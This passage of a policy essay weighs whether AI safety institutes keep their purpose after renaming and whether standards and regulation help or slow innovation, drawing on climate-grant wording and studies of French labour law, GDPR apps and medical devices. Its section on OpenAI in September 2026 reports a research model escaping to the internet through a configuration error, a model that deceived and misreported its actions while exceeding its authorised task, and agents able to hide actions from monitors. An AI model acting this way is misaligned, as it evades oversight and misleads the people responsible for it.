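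Staff also decide what they can publish, often without orders. In 2017 William Easterling, who ran the geosciences directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university research, told a climate scientist that the agency did not want to "poke the bear". He called the term "climate change" a "polarizing icon". Several scientists told NPR that his remarks were one reason they kept the phrase out of their grant proposals. At the imaginary institute, the team might finish a report on models that resist shutdown and withhold it until after the next budget.

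A few years later, a new minister might take over knowing only that she has inherited a security institute. If an adviser asked whether six people should still be studying shutdown, she might say it sounds like a job for a university. The work would then end without anyone having publicly argued that the risk is unimportant.

### What each side should expect

Neither side stated any predictions, but their arguments imply some for each of the seven points an outsider can compare before and after a body changes its name.

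| Point | If the new name protects the work | If the new name changes the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | The official list gets shorter, but managers read it generously | Risks without an attacker disappear |
| Tests run | Staff run the same tests, perhaps under new headings | Tests for the missing risks stop, often when the people who run them leave |
| Access before release | Companies keep giving it, or give more | Companies give it for security tests and resist the rest |
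| Publication | Findings appear in more neutral language | Findings on the missing risks stop appearing |
| Staff and money | They hold steady or grow | They move towards security and help for industry, and may still grow |
| Independence | No change | Ministers and companies gain more say over the work |
| Influence | Officials who distrusted "safety" start to listen | Officials act on security findings and ignore the others |

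A bigger budget or a long list of cyber tests therefore proves little. The useful evidence concerns risks that the new word leaves out, such as unintended malfunctions. If tests disappear only after staff leave, a comparison made in the first month will support Carson's view even if Carvão is right.

A government that wants an institute to do different work will probably change its name and instructions together. The effect of wording alone is easier to see among researchers who changed their terms without anyone ordering them to change their research.

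### Climate research without "climate change"

Some American climate scientists avoided the phrase "climate change" in grant applications after Trump first took office in 2017. NPR's journalists counted NSF grants with the phrase in the title or public summary. The number had been declining steadily, and in 2017 it fell by 40%, according to WBUR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts*. Grants that mentioned "extreme weather" or "environmental change" increased slightly. Four researchers admitted that they had removed "climate change" from proposals or summaries, or had advised graduate students who did.

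Much of this renaming looks like protection for the work. Even the scientists who avoided the phrase told NPR they had seen no direct political meddling in funding decisions. Some said NSF officers encouraged them to take it out of the public description after the agency had approved the project, so only the description changed. Michael Dietze, a climate scientist at Boston University, thought the officers were "genuinely trying to protect U.S. science". Researchers had done the same before, describing early studies of human sexuality as work on "fertility-related behavior".

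The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, objected that use of the phrase had already dropped significantly under President Obama. NPR itself had found a steady decline, so the objection is fair against anyone who attributes the whole 40% to Trump, but it doesn't refute the researchers' own admissions.

The decline was far larger in Trump's second term. The environmental magazine Grist found 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025. Grist called this a 77% fall, but its counts give 83%. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose again. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, said he had seen grants that were obviously about climate change "get through with no problem" as long as they avoided the phrase.

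In some cases, though, the new words changed the research, or at least the promises in the proposal. Ford's team had told the NSF in late 2024 that it would talk to a diverse group of farmers. After Trump returned to office, the agency liked the project but wanted the team to replace that line with a promise to talk to "all American farmers". The team agreed and got its grant. The important question is whether it then interviewed different people, which can't be determined from the wording.

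Ethan Roberts, a union president at an Agriculture Department laboratory in Illinois, gave a clearer example. After managers circulated more than 100 terms to avoid, his colleagues stopped asking how certain conditions cause a crop disease to behave and instead described what the disease does under those conditions. Roberts called this "just changing the focus". But a farmer who wants to know how much worse the disease will get as summers grow hotter needs the causal answer, which a description may not give him.

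New vocabulary can also outlast the pressure that produced it. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and has "kind of just stuck with that ever since". Dietze worried that if every group invents its own substitute, researchers who no longer share a term may stop finding one another. The same could happen to AI researchers if one laboratory labels its work on loss of control "security", another "reliability" and a third "standards".

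### What counts of words can show

The fall from 889 grants to 148 has at least three possible causes. The NSF may have approved fewer climate projects, researchers may have proposed fewer, or they may have proposed the same ones in different words. Grist thought both fewer approvals and rewording played a part, but the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

The number of grants that mention a term can also fall because an agency makes fewer grants overall. If an agency makes 1,000 grants one year and 600 the next, and 10% mention climate in both years, the count drops from 100 to 60 while the share stays the same. This affects counts at the NSF, which by September had issued over 40% fewer research grants in 2026 than in recent years, according to Zhang (2026). Counts of terms on web pages can also be incomplete. *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*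 compared pages that existed in both years and found that cabinet departments used "climate change" less and "energy independence" more. Because the sample left out pages created in between, it largely underestimated how often the administration added its own favoured terms.

The best attempt to separate changes in wording from changes in research is a study of economists, *Science under Threat?* (2026). Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. In early 2025, newspapers published lists of words that federal agencies were flagging, among them "women", "equity" and "climate crisis". The lists did not apply to working papers, so economists were free to ignore them. Rohner and colleagues compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less. They used a language model to check the context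 of each flagged word, because "equity" in an economics paper often means shares in a company.

After the lists appeared, the share of papers that used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. If the lists had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. When Rohner and colleagues classified economists by their own university instead of by their team of co-authors, the gap was smaller and could easily have been chance. The gap persisted when they left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, which points to self-censorship rather than grant conditions.

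They then asked the language model what each abstract was about, without showing it the list. Compared with other American economists, those at the more dependent universities seem to have dropped the flagged environmental words but kept the topic. This finding is tentative because only 44 of their papers from 2025 on used a flagged environmental word. On gender and race, both the use of flagged words and work on the topics fell. Before 2025, 85% of papers on those subjects used a flagged word, compared with 25% of papers on the environment. The words are harder to avoid in work on gender, since describing a pay gap between men and women is difficult without mentioning women, while a study of smog can do without any word on the list.

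AI testers face both situations. They can measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen without using the word "safety", so that work should survive almost any change of name. A study of whether a hiring program penalizes women is harder to describe in neutral terms, and would be easier to lose.

The climate scientists also had an advantage over the AI institutes because they chose "extreme weather" themselves, to get past officials who might have objected to the plainer phrase. Kyle and Lutnick chose the institutes' new names, and they could ask the staff what they were working on. A new name may protect a test from a legislator who dislikes the word "safety" and never looks further, but not from a minister who knows about the test and wants it to stop.

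## The argument that standards and risk management help innovation

When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute, he promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, but the new name included both "standards" and "innovation". Carvão called his statement "somewhat contradictory" because the centre was supposed to hold companies to national security standards without letting those standards limit them. There is no contradiction if standards help innovators, and officials of both American parties have argued that they do.

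Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, summarised the argument in November 2024 at the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation," she said, according to TIME. The technology lobby group TechNet welcomed the meeting and called for joint work to "accelerate innovation and mitigate potential risks". Trump's officials made a similar argument in their AI Action Plan of July 2025. In a passage quoted in Goodwin's *America's AI Action Plan Emphasizes Governance and Risk Management* (2025), they wrote that the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large organisations, rather than a shortage of models. They blamed distrust, complicated regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards".

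Raimondo's slogan is easy to agree with because it merges at least five claims. Each holds only under certain conditions.

### Five claims

Buyers can't compare products if every seller measures them differently. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs for writing up doctors' notes. One seller reports errors in 3% of notes, the other in 3% of sentences. If each note has 20 sentences and errors occur at random, the second program makes errors in about 46% of notes. With a shared way of counting, the hospital would know this before it signed a contract.

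The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* makes this claim about AI models in general, and proposes a national laboratory to develop standard measurements. It also states the main condition, that a test must predict how well a model will perform real tasks. If companies can train their models to do well only on the test, the scores will mislead buyers who use them to compare models.

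The claim about adoption is the most popular with politicians. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, the industry that checks AI systems for the people who use them. She called trust and reliability "absolutely critical to adoption" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, gave a more practical reason at a summit in India. She said businesses that build AI into their work expect that they "will likely be sued if this goes wrong".

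Trevor Hughes, who chaired her panel, said that when the White House got electric light in 1891, President Harrison and his wife were so afraid of the switches that they hired an electrician to flip them. Hughes's moral was that people won't use what they don't trust, according to the transcript of Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026). But the Harrisons did use electric light, by paying somebody else to take the risk, and a large company can do much the same with a consultant or an insurer.

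Testing speeds adoption only if distrust is holding buyers back. A hospital may trust a program but lack the money to buy it or the staff to run it. The Action Plan also listed complicated regulation as an obstacle, and testing a model won't simplify that. The plan's remedy, as ANSI (2025) quotes it, was for NIST to bring together people in fields such as healthcare, energy and farming to speed up national standards and to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". Measuring productivity matters because a buyer may distrust a seller's promises about usefulness more than its promises about safety.

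Common standards can also make entering a market cheaper. In February 2026 the renamed American centre started a programme on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as shopping or managing email. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that innovators might otherwise face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". A start-up whose agent books flights might have to write separate software for 40 airlines. If the airlines agreed on one way to connect, it would write the software once. A large competitor could afford to write all 40 versions, so the start-up gains more from the standard.

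The same reasoning applies to trade, provided that other countries accept the standard. A company that has to pass one test in America and a different one in Europe pays for both. However, a standard for connecting agents to airlines could succeed completely without making any agent safer. NIST's programme also includes research on the security of agents, but the start-up's saving comes from the common connection.

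Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a 2024 interview, that something going wrong "can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation", so companies had good reason to test early. This is true if the test finds the fault, early repair costs less than late repair, and the company itself bears the losses from a failure.

The remaining claim is that standards make regulation more predictable. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, calls for a "predictable, rigorous process" between the laboratory and the market, and compares it to drug approval. Investors can plan around a known requirement more easily than around one that might appear next year. Raimondo added that safety work could spare companies "overly burdensome regulation" later, presumably because legislators tend to write their harshest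 rules after a disaster. But any stable policy offers predictability, and investors would be at least as pleased with a believable promise of no rules for ten years.

Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, often comes up in this debate, but she makes a different argument. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she rejects the idea that Europe trails the United States in technology because European rules are stricter. She attributes America's lead to more basic features of its legal system and technology sector, which Europe has failed to copy. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts her view with JD Vance's warning in Paris that regulation had made Europe late to the AI race.

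If Bradford is right, Vance's main example is much weaker. But even if strict rules were not what held Europe back, it doesn't follow that rules help innovation. She was also writing about privacy, antitrust and content moderation, which are rather different from testing an AI model for dangerous abilities.

### Which kind of rule

Raimondo's speech also shows how easily a speaker can move from one kind of rule to another. She said the US institute was "not a regulator" and praised OpenAI and Anthropic for submitting models to voluntary tests. But in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she also said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." If the government enforced that requirement, it would be running a licensing system, a power the British institute's founders had expressly declined.

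The claims about comparison and trade apply best to voluntary standards. Companies adopt a voluntary standard when it saves them money or wins them customers, and a bad one can fall out of use. However, a voluntary standard can't restrain a company that gains by ignoring it. It may also become compulsory in practice, for example if every large hospital refuses to buy from sellers that don't follow it.

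A disclosure duty requires companies to publish test results or report accidents. This helps buyers if every company reports in the same form, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix a fault. In September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that a bipartisan bill concentrated on reports after the event. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. The Center for Data Innovation (2025) had asked the US institute for national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such a database is very useful for faults that recur and do limited damage each time. But Warner had in mind AI agents taking over a water system or a hospital, and the first such incident might be a catastrophe.

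Under liability, a company has to pay for the harm its product causes. No official tells its engineers how to test the product, so they can decide for themselves, and the threat of a large bill gives them a reason to decide carefully. But liability is unpredictable, because a court may take years to decide what the company should have done. It also works poorly against a start-up that would go bankrupt before it paid.

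Only licensing stops a company from releasing a product until somebody else approves it. That makes it the strongest protection against a reckless company, but also the hardest measure to defend as a way to speed up innovation, since careful companies have to wait too. Sean Cairncross, Trump's National Cyber Director, wanted AI to be both secure and quickly deployed, but without a "top-down regulatory regime", according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. This position is consistent, because one can believe that voluntary standards speed up adoption while licences slow it down.

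### When does a test pay for itself?

A little arithmetic shows how much Kelly's claim depends on its conditions. The company and all the numbers here are invented.

A company can test each new model before release, which delays the release by 2 weeks. If it skips the test and the model has a serious fault, the company loses 12 weeks withdrawing, repairing and relaunching it. We assume for now that the test catches every fault and that a fault caught early takes no time to repair.

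If the chance of a fault is *p*, skipping the test delays a release by 12*p* weeks on average, while testing always takes 2 weeks. Testing therefore saves time on average when *p* is greater than 2/12, or about 17%. It saves the company an average of one week per release if one release in four has a fault, but adds 0.8 of a week if only one in ten does.

If the test catches only half the faults, testing takes 2 weeks plus another 6*p* weeks for the faults that slip through, so the threshold rises to about 33%. A test that catches a share *c* of faults saves time when *p* exceeds 2/(12*c*). A test that catches fewer than one fault in six can never save time, even if every model is faulty. People who want more testing therefore have to show both that the models are dangerous and that the tests are good.

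If a fault caught before release still takes 4 weeks to fix, catching it saves 8 weeks instead of 12. The threshold then rises to 25% for the perfect test and 50% for the one that misses half.

So far the calculation counts only the company's own time. Suppose a faulty model also harms customers and strangers as much as a 48-week delay would harm the company. The total harm from a failure is now equivalent to a 60-week delay, and the perfect test (again assuming instant repairs) is worth running if the chance of a fault is above about 3%. A company that puts the chance at 10% would save time by skipping the test, even though the test is well worth running for society as a whole. Liability would narrow the gap between the company's interest and society's, because the company would have to pay for the damage.

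Competition raises the threshold, the chance of a fault above which testing is worthwhile. A company that spends 2 weeks testing may also lose customers to a competitor that skips the test and releases first. If losing those customers is as bad as another 4 weeks of delay, the total loss is equivalent to 6 weeks, and testing is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault exceeds 50%. A law requiring both companies to test would bring the threshold back to 17%, since neither would gain a lead. Each company might therefore reasonably support the law but skip the test without it.

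The law wouldn't bind a competitor in another country, though, which is the strongest part of the argument about China. Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon official for digital technology, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. But he also said that American companies were ahead and would stay ahead, which suggests that they could run a short test without losing their lead.

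### OpenAI in September 2026

OpenAI has since faced this choice in practice. In September 2026, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

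During the pause, OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

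Supporters of testing can cite both episodes. They can argue that closing escape routes from the laboratory was well worth eleven days, and that the tests of Astra found the problem while it affected only OpenAI. The search for flaws also helped people outside the company. It found a weakness in Brotli, a compression tool used in popular web software, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but did not release updated versions until later.

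The decision can also be read the other way, because it left OpenAI without the product. The Wall Street Journal saw it as one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Jain's remark about a trade-off is also hard to reconcile with Raimondo's slogan. But the Wall Street Journal's concern was the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's model would have had the same faults without the tests.

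Astra is a harder case than the invented example, because OpenAI lost the whole release by catching the fault. If repairing a model takes as long as recalling it, a test saves the company no time. The only people who benefit are those the faulty model would have harmed, and nobody can say with confidence how much harm Astra would have done.

The episodes are better evidence about testing than about standards or regulation. OpenAI applied its own bar, so opponents of new rules can fairly point out that the company stopped by itself. The case for outside checks can draw on a review earlier in 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards,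 but the reviewers hadn't verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations bore part of the risk but had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested.

### Where safety and speed conflict

The fixed cost of testing is hardest on small companies, so the charge of regulatory capture has some force even if no large company intends it. The Observer article concedes that America may not manage to write strict rules without creating "a bureaucratic process that prevents smaller companies from competing". Public testing facilities can reduce the burden. Kendall's government, for instance, is setting up "sandboxes" where companies can try out AI products safely. But such facilities need funding, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that a national laboratory for evaluating models would need millions of dollars'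 worth of computing a year.

Standards can also hold back a young technology. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the biggest regulatory barriers to AI come from old rules in fields such as healthcare and finance, which "codify the best practices of a bygone, pre-AI era". It is criticizing regulations, but AI standards can become outdated in the same way, and faster. For example, a test written for chatbots that answer questions is of little use for agents that work alone for hours.

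The usual remedy is to specify a result and leave the method open. A hospital standard might allow no more than one wrong dose in 10,000, instead of requiring a nurse to check every dose. Engineers can then use a better method if they find one. But this requires someone to measure the result reliably, and the Federation of American Scientists wants a new laboratory because it believes nobody can yet do that well for advanced models. Until that changes, the people who write standards will be tempted to prescribe methods at the stage when methods are changing fastest.

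Finally, some people want to slow down because they think the danger requires it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to White's summary in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, his reason was that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance could handle. Amodei's policy is meant to cause delay, so telling him that good standards would get products to market sooner wouldn't address his concern.

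In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Daniel Castro opposes a slowdown but accepts testing and supports spending on security, monitoring and the containment of models. He says there is no empirical basis for putting a number on the chance that AI will exterminate humanity. He adds that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for finding weaknesses and testing safeguards. OpenAI's agents did this when they looked for escape routes, and the ways out they found also showed why the company needed the safeguards.

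The Observer article proposes, as a compromise, letting development continue at full speed and slowing only the release of new models. This would deal with a product like Astra, but it wouldn't have helped with the research model that reached the internet in September, because OpenAI had not released it to anyone. If a model can do damage while still in the laboratory, the checks have to begin there, and they may well slow development.

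Raimondo's case for safety went beyond speed. In the same speech she said that "we cannot release models that will endanger people", and she asked for development at a pace that would let society adjust. Lutnick kept only the commercial half of her argument when he chose the name. An institute that justifies its budget by the products it helps to sell can easily defend testing whether a note-taking program makes mistakes. It will have more trouble defending a test that delays a company's product launch, unless its director is free to say that the delay was worth it.

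## What studies show about rules, standards and the pace of innovation

Economists have long measured how rules affect innovation in other industries. Their main difficulty is that they cannot observe the same industry with and without a rule at the same time. Comparing countries is a poor substitute, because a country with strict labour laws usually differs from a lenient one in many other ways. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, also note that innovative countries may be less likely to adopt strict rules, which would make the rules look more harmful than they are. The better studies use a quirk in the law that treats similar companies differently, or a date on which a rule suddenly changed.

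### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees has none of these duties but is otherwise much the same. So if companies just below 50 employees patent less than their size would suggest, the law is a likely reason.

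Aghion and colleagues followed 182,347 French companies between 1994 and 2007, all of which had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of companies that patented rose almost linearly with size, except for a sharp drop just below 50 employees. An owner with 48 employees who invents a better valve may have to hire five people to make it, and a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council. Some owners apparently chose not to innovate for this reason.

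But owners who keep their companies at 49 employees might simply be less ambitious. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied how companies responded when foreign demand for their products grew for reasons outside their control. For instance, a company that already exported cars to China in 2000 gained from the later boom in Chinese car buying. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, growing demand generally led to more patents about two years later, but the response was far weaker at companies with 45 to 49 employees.

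The estimate for the whole economy comes from a mathematical model, in which the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from companies above the 50-employee threshold, which gain less from growing than they would without the rules. The drop below 50 employees is directly visible in the data, but the 5.7% figure depends on the model being right. Some companies may also misreport their size, a problem that *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) examines in France. If a company recorded at 49 employees really has 53, comparisons between companies on either side of the threshold become less reliable.

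The most important inventions hardly suffered, since the drop in innovation below 50 employees is barely visible among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most. An owner who is going to grow past 50 employees anyway has a reason to do it with a major invention. But other studies of labour law disagree. According to Aghion and colleagues, Griffith and Macartney (2014) compared subsidiaries of multinational companies under different job-protection laws and found that radical innovation suffered but small improvements did not. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2013) found more innovation where American states had protected workers against dismissal, perhaps because inventors with safe jobs don't have to worry that the company will push them out and keep the gains.

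### Apps after the European data protection law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applied to companies anywhere that handled Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared. The number of new apps entering the store then fell by 47.2%.

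The apps that left had only about 3% of the market between them, so few people missed them. The apps that never appeared may have mattered more, because the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so discouraging launches prevents successful apps as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. That figure comes from a model of demand and leaves out most of the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive data, such as a user's location or contacts, fell from roughly 50% to 44%, though it was already falling before the law.

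The study's weak point is that it has no comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by European developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the numbers would be the same if something else had caused apps to disappear everywhere.

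Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the number of apps in Google's store fell because Google removed outdated ones, not because of the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it then purged the store of outdated apps for the first time in ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in the spring of 2018, more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store showed no comparable drop.

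This is a strong objection to the finding about apps that left, but a weaker one to the finding about new apps. By late 2018, the number of new apps per quarter had also fallen by half in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. But the decline began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, though developers might have been losing interest in making apps anyway.

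A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence of the cause. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These are developers' own accounts, and the survey missed those who had already given up. The law probably did keep some apps off the market, but the true effect could be much smaller than half. The study was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

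### Medical devices

Of these cases, medical device regulation is the closest to a licensing system for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Makers of the riskiest devices must run clinical trials, and approval costs them $75 million on average. Makers of medium-risk devices must show that their device resembles one already on sale, which costs $24 million and takes about ten months. Makers of the simplest devices only have to register with the agency.

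Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared approval times for the first medical device of each kind with those for the devices that followed. Her working paper covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first devices waited 34% longer, or 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months instead of 21. She estimates the cost of the extra wait at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for the company that came first.

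Stern found that the FDA's approval times had little to do with how novel a technology was. The delay came mainly from confusion about the application, because the company didn't know which data to collect and the agency didn't know how to judge what it received. When the FDA kept the approval requirement but published guidance on what it involved for nine kinds of device, later applicants got through about 40% faster, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

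Two studies of other products have similar findings. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* finds that uncertainty about the rules slowed nanomedicine's move from research to applications after the FDA reported in 2007 on its regulatory approach to the field, particularly on emerging topics. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* covers medical software in Europe and identifies lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups.

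In a comment on her own project, Stern (2013) noted that her result applies only to devices that eventually won approval and stayed on the market. The sample excludes dangerous implants that the FDA rejected, so her figures measure the burden of the review but not the injuries it prevented.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured innovation and injuries in cases where the FDA moved an existing type of device, such as soft contact lenses, into a less demanding class. Manufacturers had little chance to prepare because they couldn't easily predict when this would happen (the decision on contact lenses took about ten years). He compared these devices with similar ones that the FDA reclassified later or not at all. Before the change, patenting had followed similar trends in the reclassified and comparison groups.

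Patent filings rose by about 200% relative to the comparison devices after devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, and by 40% after devices moved from the middle class to the lowest. Medical procedures that used the devices also became 25% cheaper after the second kind of move. Small companies and those with little experience of the FDA increased their innovation most. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after either kind of move, and harmful incidents became less common after the second.

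Devices became safer after the government stopped reviewing them, which Rogers attributes to lawsuits. FDA approval had protected manufacturers from many claims by injured patients, and makers of devices in the lowest class lost that protection. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. When the FDA later deregulated devices whose makers had no legal protection to lose, their safety record hardly changed, as one would expect if he is right. He also cites evidence from Galasso and Luo (2018) that liability itself discourages innovation and can ruin smaller companies.

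However, the FDA relaxed its rules only for products already on the market, and it chose them partly because they had caused little trouble. The results are therefore little evidence about devices that nobody has used before. For new devices, Grennan and Town (2015) reached a conclusion more favourable to regulators in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They compared the United States with the EU, which required less testing. More testing delays a product and raises its cost, but it gives doctors more information about whether the product works. In their model, American policy was close to the best possible for patients and companies combined, and Europe would have gained from more testing. Monitoring devices after their release could have brought further gains.

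The two studies are compatible. Grennan and Town, according to Rogers, looked at high-risk heart devices, where a bad product can kill and quality is hard to judge in advance. Rogers looked at products whose risks the FDA already understood. Together, the studies support strict tests at first and lighter rules as evidence of safety accumulates.

Europe has since tightened its device rules, but there is little evidence on the results. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that, until recently, the claim that the resulting delays reduced innovation rested mostly on what companies said about themselves. It describes a 2026 model in which delays reduce innovation because patents run from the day of filing, so every extra month of assessment is a month of lost protection. The model predicts that three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development work aimed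 at the European market by about 13%, but nobody has yet observed companies responding this way.

### Standards compared with regulation

The studies so far concern compulsory rules. Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, compared these with formal standards, which industry committees agree on. They used a German survey in which companies describe their innovation work to study how efficiently companies innovated, or roughly how much they got for their effort. If two companies each spend €1 million on new products and one earns €5 million from them while the other earns €3 million, the first is more efficient.

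In markets with low uncertainty, regulation was associated with higher efficiency and formal standards with lower efficiency. In markets with high uncertainty, the reverse was true.

Blind and colleagues explain this with two ideas, unequal information and regulatory capture. In a new market, officials know much less than engineers and can easily require the wrong thing, while a standards committee can draw on the engineers' knowledge. In a settled market, officials have had time to learn, but established companies have also learned how to run the committee and may write a standard that suits their products.

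This survey has no sharp cutoff like the French study's 50-employee threshold, and companies that face heavy regulation may be in harder businesses to begin with. It is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the French study. It also measures only innovation. A regulation can make companies less efficient at producing new products and still be worthwhile because of the accidents it prevents.

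### The Porter hypothesis

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that some regulations, such as environmental ones, can increase innovation. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. For example, a factory that has to cut its solvent waste might discover a process that needs less solvent and saves money every year. Some economists object that a sensible manager would have found the saving without the rule. The usual reply is that managers are busy and don't look for such savings until a deadline forces them to.

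A good test of the hypothesis has to separate two claims, that a rule may change what people invent and that it may leave the company better off than it was without the rule. The solvent rule changes what people invent if it leads the factory to patent a cleaner process, but the company is better off only if the savings exceed the cost of finding and installing that process.

Some evidence supports the first claim, though it doesn't always reflect well on regulation. According to Aghion and colleagues, French companies with just under 50 employees became more likely to patent labour-saving technology when demand grew. Automation let them produce more without hiring a fiftieth person and coming under the law. The law did prompt innovation, but legislators wanted to give workers a voice and presumably didn't intend to encourage companies to replace them with machines.

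Rogers offers a more encouraging example. After the FDA stopped reviewing certain devices and lawsuits became a threat, inventors wrote more about safety in their patents. The pressure came from liability, and it appeared only after the government had withdrawn a different rule. Anyone making a Porter-style argument therefore has to specify which rule they mean, because this case doesn't show that regulation in general prompts innovation.

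These studies give less support to the second claim. The German finding that companies in settled markets innovated more efficiently under regulation comes closest to supporting it. But this gives little support for regulating frontier AI for the sake of innovation, because the frontier AI market is among the least settled.

The hypothesis could still be true of some safety problems. If a law required companies to keep AI agents inside their test environments, engineers might invent better ways to contain them, and other software companies could use the results. OpenAI's discovery of the flaw in Brotli shows that such work can help outsiders, though no law required it.

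### How far the results carry over to frontier models

None of these studies measures the effect of an AI law, and their methods would be hard to apply to one. The French study worked because thousands of companies had close to 50 employees. Some of the AI rules that Anthropic has supported also have thresholds, set by revenue or training spending, but only a few companies build frontier models. If one of them kept its spending just below a limit, an economist couldn't tell whether the reason was the law or a shortage of chips.

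Studies of the EU's AI Act would face the same problem as studies of the GDPR. If companies comply by changing their models for customers everywhere, no unaffected group remains for comparison. How to measure innovation is also unclear. Patents miss much of what AI companies discover, because companies can keep training methods secret. A count of public releases would miss models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI research model that reached the internet.

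The results from other industries nevertheless favour some kinds of rule over others.

| Kind of rule | Does the evidence favour it, as far as innovation is concerned? |
|---|---|
| Published guidance on what a test requires | Yes. Approval became much faster for later medical devices |
| Voluntary standards | Yes in uncertain markets, no in settled ones |
| Approval before sale for new, high-risk products | Mixed. It delays them, but the information may be worth the delay |
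| Approval before sale for familiar products | No. Patenting rose when the FDA relaxed it, without a significant rise in injuries |
| Liability | Mixed. It encourages work on safety but can discourage other innovation |
| The same duties for every product in a market | Probably not. They seem to deter small developers |
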